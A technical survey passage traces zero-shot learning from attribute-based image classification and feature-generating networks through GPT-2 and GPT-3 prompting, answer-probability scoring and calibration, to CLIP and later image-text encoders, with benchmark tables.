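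Each species in the bird dataset has values for 312 attributes. With these attributes, the method reached an area under the curve of 0.34, the same as with the average of just two photographs per species. With all the available photographs it reached 0.54, close to the 0.59 of an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images of all 200 species.

Word vectors helped SynC less than a single photograph of each class did. On a set of 2,000 ImageNet classes, half of them unseen, the area was 0.04 with word vectors of the class names, learned from Wikipedia, 0.08 with one photograph per class and 0.25 with a hundred. The ordinary classifier reached 0.35.

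### Invented features for unseen classes

Calibrated stacking corrects the scores after training, whereas Xian, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) filled the gap in the training data. In *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning*, they trained a network to generate image features for classes without photographs, so that an ordinary classifier could then train on every class.

Their system adapts the generative adversarial network, in which two networks compete. The generator G receives a class signature c and a list of random numbers z, and produces a made-up list of 2,048 image features, x̃ = G(z, c). The discriminator D receives a list of features together with the signature and tries to give real features higher scores than made-up ones. Both train on the seen classes only. The objective is

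min over G, max over D: E[D(x, c)] − E[D(x̃, c)] − λ E[(‖∇D(x̂, c)‖ − 1)²] + β L

where E means the average over examples and x is a list of real features. The first two terms measure how well D separates real features from invented ones, which D tries to increase and G to reduce. The third term keeps D's scores from changing too steeply, which makes training more stable. It applies at points x̂ that lie between real and invented features.

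The last term, L, is the error that a separate classifier, trained beforehand on real features of the seen classes, makes on the invented features. Without L, the generator could produce features that look realistic but do not clearly belong to any one class, so features invented for a horse might not be recognisable as a horse's.

Once the generator works on seen classes, the researchers give it the signature of an unseen class, such as zebra, and draw new random numbers to generate as many examples of zebra features as they like. They then train a classifier on real features from the seen classes and generated features from the unseen ones. The horse classifier is now trained to reject zebra examples, which Chao and colleagues had found missing from training.

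Increasing the number of generated examples per class from 1 to 100 raised accuracy on unseen classes from 28.2% to 56.5% on the birds and from 37.9% to 66.5% on a collection of flowers. Training ESZSL on generated features as well as real ones raised its harmonic mean on the animals from 12.1% to 43.6%. The best results came from an ordinary classifier, which could not be used in a zero-shot test without generated examples.

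Both remedies used the new splits and ResNet features, so their harmonic means, in percent, can go side by side:

| Method | Animals | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 27.5 | 34.4 | 26.3 |
| ALE with calibrated stacking | 59.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |
| ALE trained with invented features | 52.0 | 47.9 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary classifier trained with invented features | 59.6 | 49.7 | 39.4 |

Most of the improvement from invented features in the generalized test could therefore have come from subtracting a constant. But calibrated stacking makes no difference when only unseen classes are possible answers, because it changes only the seen classes' scores. Invented features still raised ALE's accuracy in that test, from 59.9% to 68.2% on the animals and from 54.9% to 61.5% on the birds.

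Generating features also worked better than generating images. Xian and colleagues used an existing system to generate 256-pixel-square images from sentences describing the classes, then extracted features from the images. On the birds, this gave a harmonic mean of 31.9%, lower than the 45.1% that ALE reached with no generated data. The images looked like birds but lacked the details that distinguish species. Generating features directly from the same sentences gave 54.0%, compared with 49.7% when generating them from attributes.

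*A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) notes that nothing ties the features the generator produces for unseen classes to real ones, so they can fall far from the true features of those classes. Adding a class also takes more work than in ESZSL, which needs only one more column in a table. Here a developer has to generate examples of the new class and retrain the final classifier.

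### New photographs of the same fifty animals

Xian and colleagues first released a longer journal version of the re-test in 2017, adding more methods and a new collection of photographs. The images in Animals with Attributes did not have public licences, so outside researchers could download only features that older programs had extracted from them and could not run new networks on the images. The replacement, AWA2, has 37,322 freely licensed photographs from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public websites. It keeps the same 50 animals and table of 85 attributes but shares no images with the original, now called AWA1.

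AWA1 and AWA2 have the same classes and attributes, so a model trained on one can be tested on the other. When trained on AWA1, ESZSL scored 58.2% on AWA1's test photographs and 58.5% on AWA2's. The other methods showed similarly small differences. Scores varied more with the training photographs than with the test photographs, and SynC fell from 54.0% to 46.6% when both sets came from AWA2 instead of AWA1. Xian and colleagues concluded that AWA2 was a good replacement for AWA1.

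The ranking of GFZSL, one of the added methods, depended heavily on the test. GFZSL represents each class as a cloud of points in the space of image features and predicts the position and spread of an unseen class's cloud from that class's signature. It ranked first when only unseen classes were possible answers, with 68.3% on AWA1. In the generalized test, its harmonic mean was 3.5% on AWA1 and zero on the bird, scene and object datasets.

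The journal version also covers transductive methods, which train on unlabelled photographs of the unseen classes. A transductive version of GFZSL scored 78.6% on AWA2, compared with 63.8% for the ordinary version. Xian and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the two kinds of method directly, since only the transductive kind trains on pictures of the test animals. The extra images did not help ALE in the generalized test on any collection.

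### The splits today

Xian and colleagues still offer the splits and image features for download. The current release, Proposed Splits Version 2.0, fixes an issue in the original division, and they found no significant difference in results. The generalized test is now normally expected for attribute-based methods. Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues (2024) call a test with only unseen classes unrealistic, because seen classes often appear in deployment.

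The splits offer less protection now than they did in 2017, though, because they only keep the test classes out of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A network pretrained on the rest of ImageNet, or on captioned photographs from the web, may well have trained on pictures of the test animals with their names attached. Its score would then measure how well it tells the animals apart, but not how well it recognises an animal from a description alone.

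## Language models given tasks in words, 2018 to 2020

Xian and colleagues designed their splits so that pretraining could not teach a model the test classes. Researchers working on text began to rely on what pretraining taught. They trained a model on a very large scale to predict the next word of ordinary writing, then tested which tasks it had learned. The meaning of "zero-shot" also changed. Romera-Paredes and Torr used it to mean that a model had been given no labelled photographs of a class, but by 2020, in work on language models, it meant that the prompt contained no solved examples.

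### GPT-1 before fine-tuning

In 2018, OpenAI, an American AI company, published its first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books to predict each token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of each task, and it beat the best published results on 9 of 12 datasets.

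"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) measured what pretraining contributed by also training the same network on the labelled examples alone. Without pretraining, the average score over eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The drop was 51 points on rating how similar two sentences are, but only seven on telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

Radford and colleagues suspected that the pretrained network could already do many of the tasks, because doing them helps to predict text. For example, a model that can tell a good review from a bad one will better predict the reviewer's closing words. They therefore tested the network before any fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities it gave to possible answers. For film reviews, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was more probable as the next token. For exam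 questions about a passage, they chose the answer whose tokens were the most probable on average.

Researchers used a language model to decide what a pronoun refers to by putting each candidate in the pronoun's place and comparing the probabilities the model gave to the rest of the sentence. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", they compared the probability of "is too big" when "it" was replaced by "the trophy" and by "the suitcase".

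Performance on these tests rose steadily during pretraining, although the training goal had nothing to do with reviews or exams. But the researchers supplied part of the solution by choosing the word "very" and the two words to compare, much as Chang and colleagues had edited their category names by hand in 2008.

### The argument for GPT-2

With GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI's researchers dropped the fine-tuning. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, began from ordinary supervised learning, in which a model estimates the probability of an output given an input:

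p(output | input)

A general system may have to do different things with the same input, such as translating an article or summarising it. It therefore has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

Some earlier systems had a separate part of the network for each task. A task can also be stated in text, so that a translation example becomes a single sequence containing the words "translate to french", then an English text, then its French translation. This is the input-space view of Larochelle and colleagues, with a phrase as the task description d(z).

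The log-probability of such a sequence splits into three parts:

log p(task, input, output) = log p(task) + log p(input | task) + log p(output | input, task)

Supervised training raises only the last part of the sum, whereas training on next-token prediction raises all of it. A model that made every part as high as the data allow would also maximize the last part, so an ideal language model would also be an ideal translator. Radford and colleagues write that the supervised objective is the unsupervised one "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence", so the global minimum of the unsupervised objective is also a global minimum of the supervised one.

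Little follows from the argument about real language models, which all fall short of the ideal. A real model might predict the English text very well and the French badly. Brown and colleagues later listed a related limitation of GPT-3, that its training goal gives every token the same weight, whether or not it matters to the answer. In preliminary experiments with sequences in this format, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn the tasks, but much more slowly than with supervised training. Even an ideal language model would only predict what people write, so it would get a fact wrong where most web pages do.

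Text on the web rarely comes with an explicit statement of a task. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn from demonstrations that people write in passing, and they found some in their training data. One page quotes "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and translates it as "Patented without government warranty". On another, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. Each passage contains an input, a correct output and a few words that indicate the task, so GPT-2 saw some examples of translation in training even though it had no labelled dataset for it.

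The training data, called WebText, came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. The researchers left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. Some test passages were in WebText anyway, which they estimated raised the scores slightly.

### GPT-2 task by task

Radford and colleagues trained four models, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and gave the name GPT-2 to the largest. By "zero-shot" they meant that they didn't change the weights or the design of the network for any task. This left them free to put whatever they liked in the prompt:

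| Task | What the prompt contained besides the new input | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (ROUGE) | "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| Answering questions about a passage (CoQA, F1) | Earlier questions about the passage, with answers | 55 | About 89 for people |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | Example pairs of sentences | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired sentences |
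| Answering factual questions (Natural Questions, % correct) | Example questions with answers | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that also search documents |

ROUGE, F1 and BLEU are scores out of 100 for how closely the wording matches what people wrote.

Only the summaries are clearly zero-shot if the term requires a prompt without demonstrations. Radford and colleagues included lines of the form "english sentence = french sentence" in the translation prompt to help the model infer the task, and solved examples in the prompt for factual questions to show that the answers should be short. Both prompts would now count as few-shot.

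The reading test, CoQA, is harder to classify as zero-shot. Each item is a conversation about a passage, and the model received the passage, the conversation so far and the label "A:". The earlier questions and answers belong to the input, since a question such as "Why?" makes no sense without them, but they are also solved examples of the same task. In one case, GPT-2's prompt contained eight answered questions about an Olympic torch relay, followed by "And did they climb any mountains?" GPT-2 answered "Everest", whereas most of the people asked had answered "yes".

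On CoQA, GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. But Radford and colleagues found that it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

The summarization results are the best evidence that words alone can select a task. People often write "TL;DR", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", before a short summary. Adding it after the article raised the score from 15.0 to 21.4. The summaries were still poor, and copying an article's first three sentences scored higher, at 31.6.

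Translation into French scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically learned dictionary. Translation into English went better because the model had learned to write English well. Even this result was surprising because the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than similar translation systems normally trained on.

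Scores rose with model size on all these tasks. The smallest model did no better on factual questions than a baseline that gives the most common answer to each type of question and is right 1.0% of the time. GPT-2 was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Radford and colleagues nevertheless judged its zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

GPT-2 lost points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, partly because it had no indication that the word had to end the sentence. It got 52.7% right, and most of its wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Banning some common words that rarely end a sentence raised the score to 63.2%.

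### GPT-3 and the number of demonstrations

GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts, and "zero-shot" now meant that the prompt contained no demonstrations.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) connect the prompting sense of "zero-shot" with the older sense about unseen classes. They cite Romera-Paredes and Torr among the earlier work on zero-shot methods, and credit GPT-2 with popularising the idea that a prompt is enough to bring out a language model's abilities. Romera-Paredes and Torr could train on thousands of labelled animals as long as none belonged to a test class, whereas Brown and colleagues required only that the prompt contain no solved examples and did not limit what the pretraining text demonstrated.

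GPT-3's scores show how much the demonstrations mattered:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

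GPT-2's 4.1% on Natural Questions should be compared with GPT-3's 29.9%, not with its 14.6%, because GPT-2's prompt contained solved examples.

Adding a single example to the prompt raised GPT-3's French translation score by 12.5 points. One pair of sentences can't teach a model French, so the example must have helped mainly by showing what the tester wanted. Brown and colleagues agree that GPT-3 must have learned translation during pretraining. They think it more likely that the model learned some other tasks from the prompt itself, such as unscrambling words or using an invented word in a sentence.

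The LAMBADA result is similar. For the few-shot test, Brown and colleagues rewrote each passage as a sentence with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word. Several such examples were enough to show that the answer is always a single final word, which GPT-2's input had not indicated. With only one example, GPT-3 did worse than with none.

Zero-shot scores improved steadily as models grew, but few-shot scores improved faster. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models use examples better. The difference also means zero-shot scores understated what the largest models could do.

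### Reading an answer from probabilities

A language model doesn't choose from a list of options. It assigns a probability to every possible text, so a tester who wants an answer to a multiple-choice question has to work it out from these probabilities. The simplest method is to calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and take the highest. When an option has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs:

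P(option | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × ...

Ranking answer options by their probability favours short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. For most tests, Brown and colleagues therefore compared the average log-probability per token.

Holtzman and colleagues found another problem, which they call surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. They illustrate it with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give a high probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so this leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

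Their remedy is to divide by the probability that the option would have without the question:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | "? the answer is:")

The score measures how much the question raises the probability of the option, so a rare phrase is no longer at a disadvantage. Here is an example with invented probabilities, in which each word is one token:

| Option | Probability after the question | Per-token average | Probability without the question | Ratio |
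|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 5 |
| Whirlpool bath | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| Cup | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Coffee cup | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The puddle has the highest plain probability. The whirlpool bath has the highest per-token average, which for a two-word option is the square root of its probability, but the coffee cup also ranks above the puddle on this measure. The whirlpool bath has the highest ratio by a wide margin.

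Rewording an answer option can change which option a language model selects. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. When Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

They compared the three methods on the largest GPT-3 model, without demonstrations. Accuracy in percent on four of the tests was:

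| Test | Highest probability | Per-token average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The ratio was the best method, or tied for best, on most of the 16 test sets at every model size, but it was the worst of the three on HellaSwag and ARC Easy. The choice of method changed the score on OpenBookQA by almost 25 points. Testers therefore have to decide which method to use. Brown and colleagues used a similar ratio for three datasets because it did better on labelled development questions, so those labels probably influenced GPT-3's scores on these datasets even when the prompt contained no demonstrations.

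Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between wordings explains the gains. In the COPA dataset, a model must choose between options such as "The bar closed because it was crowded" and "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". They reversed each item, so that the model compared "It was crowded so the bar closed" with "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". This meant they measured the probability of the same text for both options, which removes the competition. They concluded that competition was the main cause of the lower scores, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over eight model sizes, reversing the items raised the plain method's accuracy by less than one point, whereas using the ratio on the original items raised it by about three.

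Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can affect the answer. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other texts. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, adding it to "puddle" would give only 0.45, so the answer would stay the same. But in the invented example above, 0.97 of the probability lies outside the list, so competition could easily decide the result.

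Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly for models trained only to predict the next token. For models that did benefit from a list of options, also using the ratio generally lowered accuracy. The researchers expect the ratio to become less useful as instruction tuning spreads.

### Correcting a bias towards some answers

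*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes a related fault, in which a model favours some answers whatever the input, because they are common words or because the prompt makes them more likely. On a balanced test with 14 topics, GPT-3 without demonstrations predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict topics more often if their names were common on the web.

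Demonstrations also bias the model, which tends to repeat labels that occur often in the prompt or near its end. In one case, a small GPT-3 model classified film reviews with 88.5% accuracy when given a negative example followed by a positive one. When the researchers swapped the two, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the input with something meaningless, such as "N/A". A fair model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but with one two-example prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability it gets for the meaningless input:

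corrected score = P(answer | input) / P(answer | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the prediction changes to "Negative". On a logarithmic scale, the division subtracts a constant from each answer's score, as calibrated stacking did for the seen animals. Chao and colleagues needed labelled images to choose their constant, whereas this method needs no data. But it assumes that the answers should be equally likely beforehand, which would be wrong for a website where nine reviews in ten are positive.

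Without demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model improved on five of six classification tests. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% for sorting news articles, from 22.0% to 59.7% for the 14 topics, and from 71.6% to 75.8% for film reviews. It stayed at 57.8% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

This correction can introduce a bias of its own in tasks that compare two texts. For a test that asks whether a sentence answers a question, *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that putting the supposedly meaningless "N/A" in both places biases the model towards "yes", apparently because the two texts are identical.

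Correcting the scores also leaves much of the effect of phrasing in place. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats without demonstrations for film reviews, including questions, conversations and imitations of web pages. With plain probabilities, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 72.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between formats. With the ratio, it averaged 74.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points.

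## CLIP: image classifiers written in words, 2017 to 2021

GPT-2 picked up some French from web pages where people had translated a phrase in passing. Photographs on the web also come with words, and Li, Jabri and colleagues at Facebook had already used them to train an image model called Visual N-Grams, described in *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data* (2016). They took about 30 million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and users' English comments on them. They listed the 142,806 phrases of one to five words that occurred more than 1,000 times in the comments, and trained a network to predict from a photograph which phrases its comment contained. Scoring whole phrases helped the model distinguish a city park from Park City, a ski resort in Utah.

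To classify the images in a new dataset, Li and colleagues looked up each class name in the phrase list and predicted the class whose phrase scored highest. They did no further training, and called this zero-shot transfer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Collection | Class names in the phrase list | Always guessing the commonest class | Visual N-Grams, listed classes only | Visual N-Grams, all classes |
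|---|---|---|---|---|
| aYahoo objects | 10 of 12 | 12.5 | 88.9 | 72.4 |
| SUN scenes | 330 of 720 | 8.6 | 34.7 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet | 326 of 1,000 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 11.5 |

The model did worst on ImageNet, partly because Flickr users rarely photograph and name uncommon breeds of dog. Its image network had an advantage there, because it began with weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Because of that pretraining, none of the 1,000 classes would have counted as unseen under the rules that Xian and colleagues proposed soon afterwards.

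### Matching pictures with captions

Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, thought that earlier attempts to learn from captions had been too small. Flickr did not have enough usable text: a collection of 100 million pictures shrank to 15 million when they kept only those with titles or descriptions in natural English, because many titles were automatic file names.

They therefore collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet. ImageNet, their main test, takes its classes from WordNet, so the queries included the name of every ImageNet class.

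CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, which is hard because people write many different things about the same picture. A simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order, learned the ImageNet classes three times as fast. Training the model only to match captions to pictures made learning another four times as efficient.

CLIP uses this matching task. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs. An image encoder turns every picture into an embedding uᵢ, and a text encoder turns every caption into an embedding tⱼ. Both are scaled to length 1, so the product uᵢ·tⱼ shows how nearly they point in the same direction. For picture i, the probability that caption j is the right one is

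p(caption j | picture i) = exp(uᵢ·tⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·tₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much small differences count, and training adjusts it along with the weights. The loss is the average of −log p for the correct captions. The program also calculates the loss in the other direction, choosing a picture for each caption, and averages the two.

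Suppose a picture of a zebra has a product of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with a caption about a horse and 0.10 with one about a bus. The right caption gets a probability of 65% at τ = 0.07, the starting value in training, and 99% at τ = 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed.

Each batch held 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each training step compared more than a billion combinations, of which 32,768 were correct. A batch of this size almost certainly includes horses as well as zebras, so the model has to learn finer distinctions than it would in a small batch, where the only wrong captions for a zebra might be about buses. The largest model based on a Vision Transformer, then a recent type of image network, trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors. Training passed through the data 32 times, and Radford and colleagues calculate that viewing that many images at one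 per second would take 405 years.

### CLIP and ESZSL compared

To build a classifier with CLIP, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and runs it through the text encoder. CLIP predicts the class whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the image's embedding. The text embeddings are the weights of a linear classifier, and the developer can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

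ESZSL, the one-line method of Romera-Paredes and Torr, also computes a new class's weights from its description, but with a single grid of numbers. Ba, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks using Textual Descriptions*, replaced the grid with a neural network that read the Wikipedia article about a bird or flower:

w_c = f(t_c)

Here t_c lists how prominent each word is in the article on class c, and w_c is the weight vector of 50 numbers. A second network also compressed the image features to 50 numbers. Ba and colleagues saved time by comparing each picture only with the classes in its own batch, as CLIP does in training. Radford and colleagues credit them with the first zero-shot image classifier of this form.

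CLIP's score still closely resembles the one in ESZSL. Let x be the features that the image encoder computes and q the features that the text encoder computes. CLIP multiplies x by one grid of weights, A, and q by another, B, to reach the shared embedding space. Apart from the scaling to length 1, the two scores are

ESZSL: xᵀ V s

CLIP: xᵀ (ABᵀ) q

| Part | ESZSL | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, x | Given, by an existing method or network | Learned |
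| Grid linking images to classes | V, learned with a formula | ABᵀ, learned step by step with the encoders |
| Description of the class | Signature s, given as a list of attribute values | Text features q, which a learned encoder computes from a given text |
| Adding a class | One more column in the attribute table | One more text |
| Training data on the animals benchmark | About 24,300 labelled photographs of 40 animals | The same 400 million captioned pictures as for any other test |

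CLIP's text features serve as the signature. In ESZSL, people decide what the numbers in a signature mean, and training fits the rest of the model to them. In CLIP, training produces the text and image features together, so a developer needs no attribute table, and no number has to correspond to a named property.

The attribute signature for "zebra" lists stripes and hooves, which the model has learned from other animals, but the word alone lists no attributes. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder from scratch, so whatever it associates with the word must come from the training captions. CLIP may also recognise some things from a description of their parts, but when it is given only a class name, its answer most likely comes from training captions containing that name.

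### A test on unseen datasets

Radford and colleagues therefore needed the broader meaning of "zero-shot", in which an unseen dataset stands in for an unseen task. They took the idea from the tests of GPT-1 and GPT-2, and wanted a similar measure of what an image model had learned to do from text.

CLIP's main result was 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. In the re-test by Xian and colleagues, ESZSL scored 0.62% on the ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because CLIP was choosing among 1,000 mostly familiar classes and ESZSL among 20,000 for which it had no pictures. CLIP's developers withheld ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs, but the pretraining data included captioned pictures of the same kinds of object.

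The comparison with Visual N-Grams is fairer, because both models were evaluated on the same test. CLIP raised accuracy from 11.5% to 76.2% on ImageNet and from 23.0% to 58.5% on the SUN scenes, and made 95% fewer errors on aYahoo. Much of this improvement came from scale, since CLIP had more than ten times the data and probably over 1,000 times the training compute. But when Radford and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP from scratch on the Flickr collection used for Visual N-Grams, it matched the older model's ImageNet score within a day on one graphics processor.

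### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet equalled that of the original ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on all the labelled ImageNet photographs. Radford and colleagues then compared CLIP on 27 datasets with linear classifiers trained on ResNet-50's features and each dataset's labelled examples. CLIP did better on 16 of the datasets without using any of those examples.

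CLIP won by more than 20 points on car models and types of food, and lost by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft variants. Radford and colleagues suspect that these differences mostly reflect how much information CLIP's captions and ImageNet's labels provided about each subject. CLIP also did well at recognising actions in video, perhaps because captions contain verbs while ImageNet's labels are nouns.

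CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, recognising tumours in lymph node tissue, counting objects, reading traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. People without special training can count and read traffic signs, so difficulty alone does not explain those two failures. Radford and colleagues doubt whether a zero-shot test of tumour recognition is meaningful, since nearly everyone would need to see examples first. CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, below a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. When Radford and colleagues searched the pretraining data, they found almost no images resembling those digits.

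Another way to judge a text description is to ask how many labelled examples it replaces. On average over 20 datasets, CLIP's zero-shot classifier matched a linear classifier trained on four labelled images per class, using the same CLIP features. The average hides a wide range:

| Dataset or summary | Labelled images per class needed to match zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|
| Flowers, and one set of satellite images | Fewer than 1 |
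| Median dataset | 5.4 |
| Mean | 20.8 |
| ImageNet | 16 |
| Highest estimate | 184 |

Chao and colleagues had estimated that a list of a bird species' attributes was about as useful to a classifier as two photographs. Text can be more useful than several pictures because it specifies which thing in the picture matters. If the only example of a class is a photograph of a dog on a beach, the class could be either dogs or beaches.

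However, a linear classifier trained on all the labelled images, using the same features, scored 10 to 25 points higher than the zero-shot one on most datasets. On ImageNet it scored 85.4%, a gain of 9.2 points. Its average accuracy fell slightly, though, on seven collections with similar classes but different kinds of image, including sketches. The classifier seems to have learned a good deal that was specific to ImageNet.

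Radford and colleagues also asked five people to sort photographs of pets into 37 breeds of cat and dog, without searching the internet. The people averaged 54% with no examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% with no labelled examples, though it had presumably trained on many captioned pictures of pets. Unlike the people, CLIP lost accuracy when first given examples, because the usual way of adding them was to fit a new classifier that ignored the class names.

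### Prompts for pictures

Class names in image datasets were often poor descriptions. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, but the text encoder receives the word "crane" for both. In the pets dataset, "boxer" is a dog, but the word alone could equally mean an athlete. Some datasets identified their classes only by number, so CLIP had no names to encode.

Captions are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}.", with the class name in the gap, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Adding a category helped on specialised datasets, as in "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." For images of text or numbers, putting the text or number in quotation marks helped.

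Using 80 templates for each class, including some that called the object big or small, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by another 3.5 points. CLIP's developers averaged each class's 80 text embeddings into one before comparing it with any picture, so classifying a picture took no more computation than with a single template. Better wording and multiple templates together added almost five points on average across 36 datasets, about as much as using four times the compute.

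The choice of classes matters as much as their wording, because CLIP always picks one from the list, even if they all fit badly. In a bias test, Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of classes that included race and gender groups, crime-related categories and non-human categories. CLIP put 14.4% of the Black faces and 5.5% of the white faces in a non-human category. Any developer can write a list like this without training a model.

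Writing prompts also lets developers tune the model on the test data. Radford and colleagues admit that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" while developing CLIP. These sets often contain thousands of labelled examples, and the researchers call access to them unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. They also describe their 27 datasets as a somewhat haphazard collection that developed alongside the model. This process did not add the labelled images to CLIP's training data, but the labels influenced which version and which prompts the developers chose. Xian and colleagues had warned against this kind of tuning in 2017.

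### Scores in 2025 and 2026

CLIP's recipe was still in use four years later, with more data and larger models. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained an image encoder of 1.9 billion weights at Meta on 5.4 billion captioned images, followed by 22 million captioned videos. The table compares it with two models from Google, using zero-shot accuracy in percent:

| Test | Perception Encoder (largest) | SigLIP 2 (largest) | CoCa |
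|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Food | 96.9 | 97.0 | – |
| Flowers | 91.4 | 91.5 | – |
| Aircraft | 78.2 | 73.6 | – |
| Satellite images | 75.8 | 75.9 | – |

CoCa, the oldest of the three, trained partly on JFT-3B, an internal Google collection that Bolya and colleagues think was probably tuned for ImageNet. Their own model scored 85.4% on ImageNet without any of its labelled examples, the same score CLIP had reached using all of them. On iNaturalist, a large collection of animal and plant species, their model scored only 41.1%, though this was higher than SigLIP 2's 31.5%. Bolya and colleagues also developed their training method by tracking zero-shot scores on ImageNet and five related test sets.

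In a later Meta project, *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained on even more data, more than 15 billion image-text pairs from Facebook and Instagram. In a comparison of image sizes, one version reached 80.0% zero-shot on ImageNet and 87.4% with a linear classifier, a gap of about seven points, compared with nine for CLIP.

General-purpose chat models now handle some of the tasks on which CLIP failed. *AdaLoop* (2026) compares several of them on 24 visual tasks, including counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes, without training them on those tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.6% on the standard questions and 80.6% on questions that differ from the benchmark's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 71.3% and 48.7%. These averages don't show how well each model counts, but CLIP could not have attempted most of the tasks, because it only measures how well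 a picture fits a text.

### The old splits applied to CLIP

Some researchers have gone back to dividing classes into seen and unseen. Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, start with an ordinary image classifier and calculate weights for classes it lacks. If the columns of W are the classifier's weights for the seen classes, the columns of Z are CLIP's text embeddings of those classes, and z is the text embedding of a new class, its weights are

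w = W · [Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹ z]

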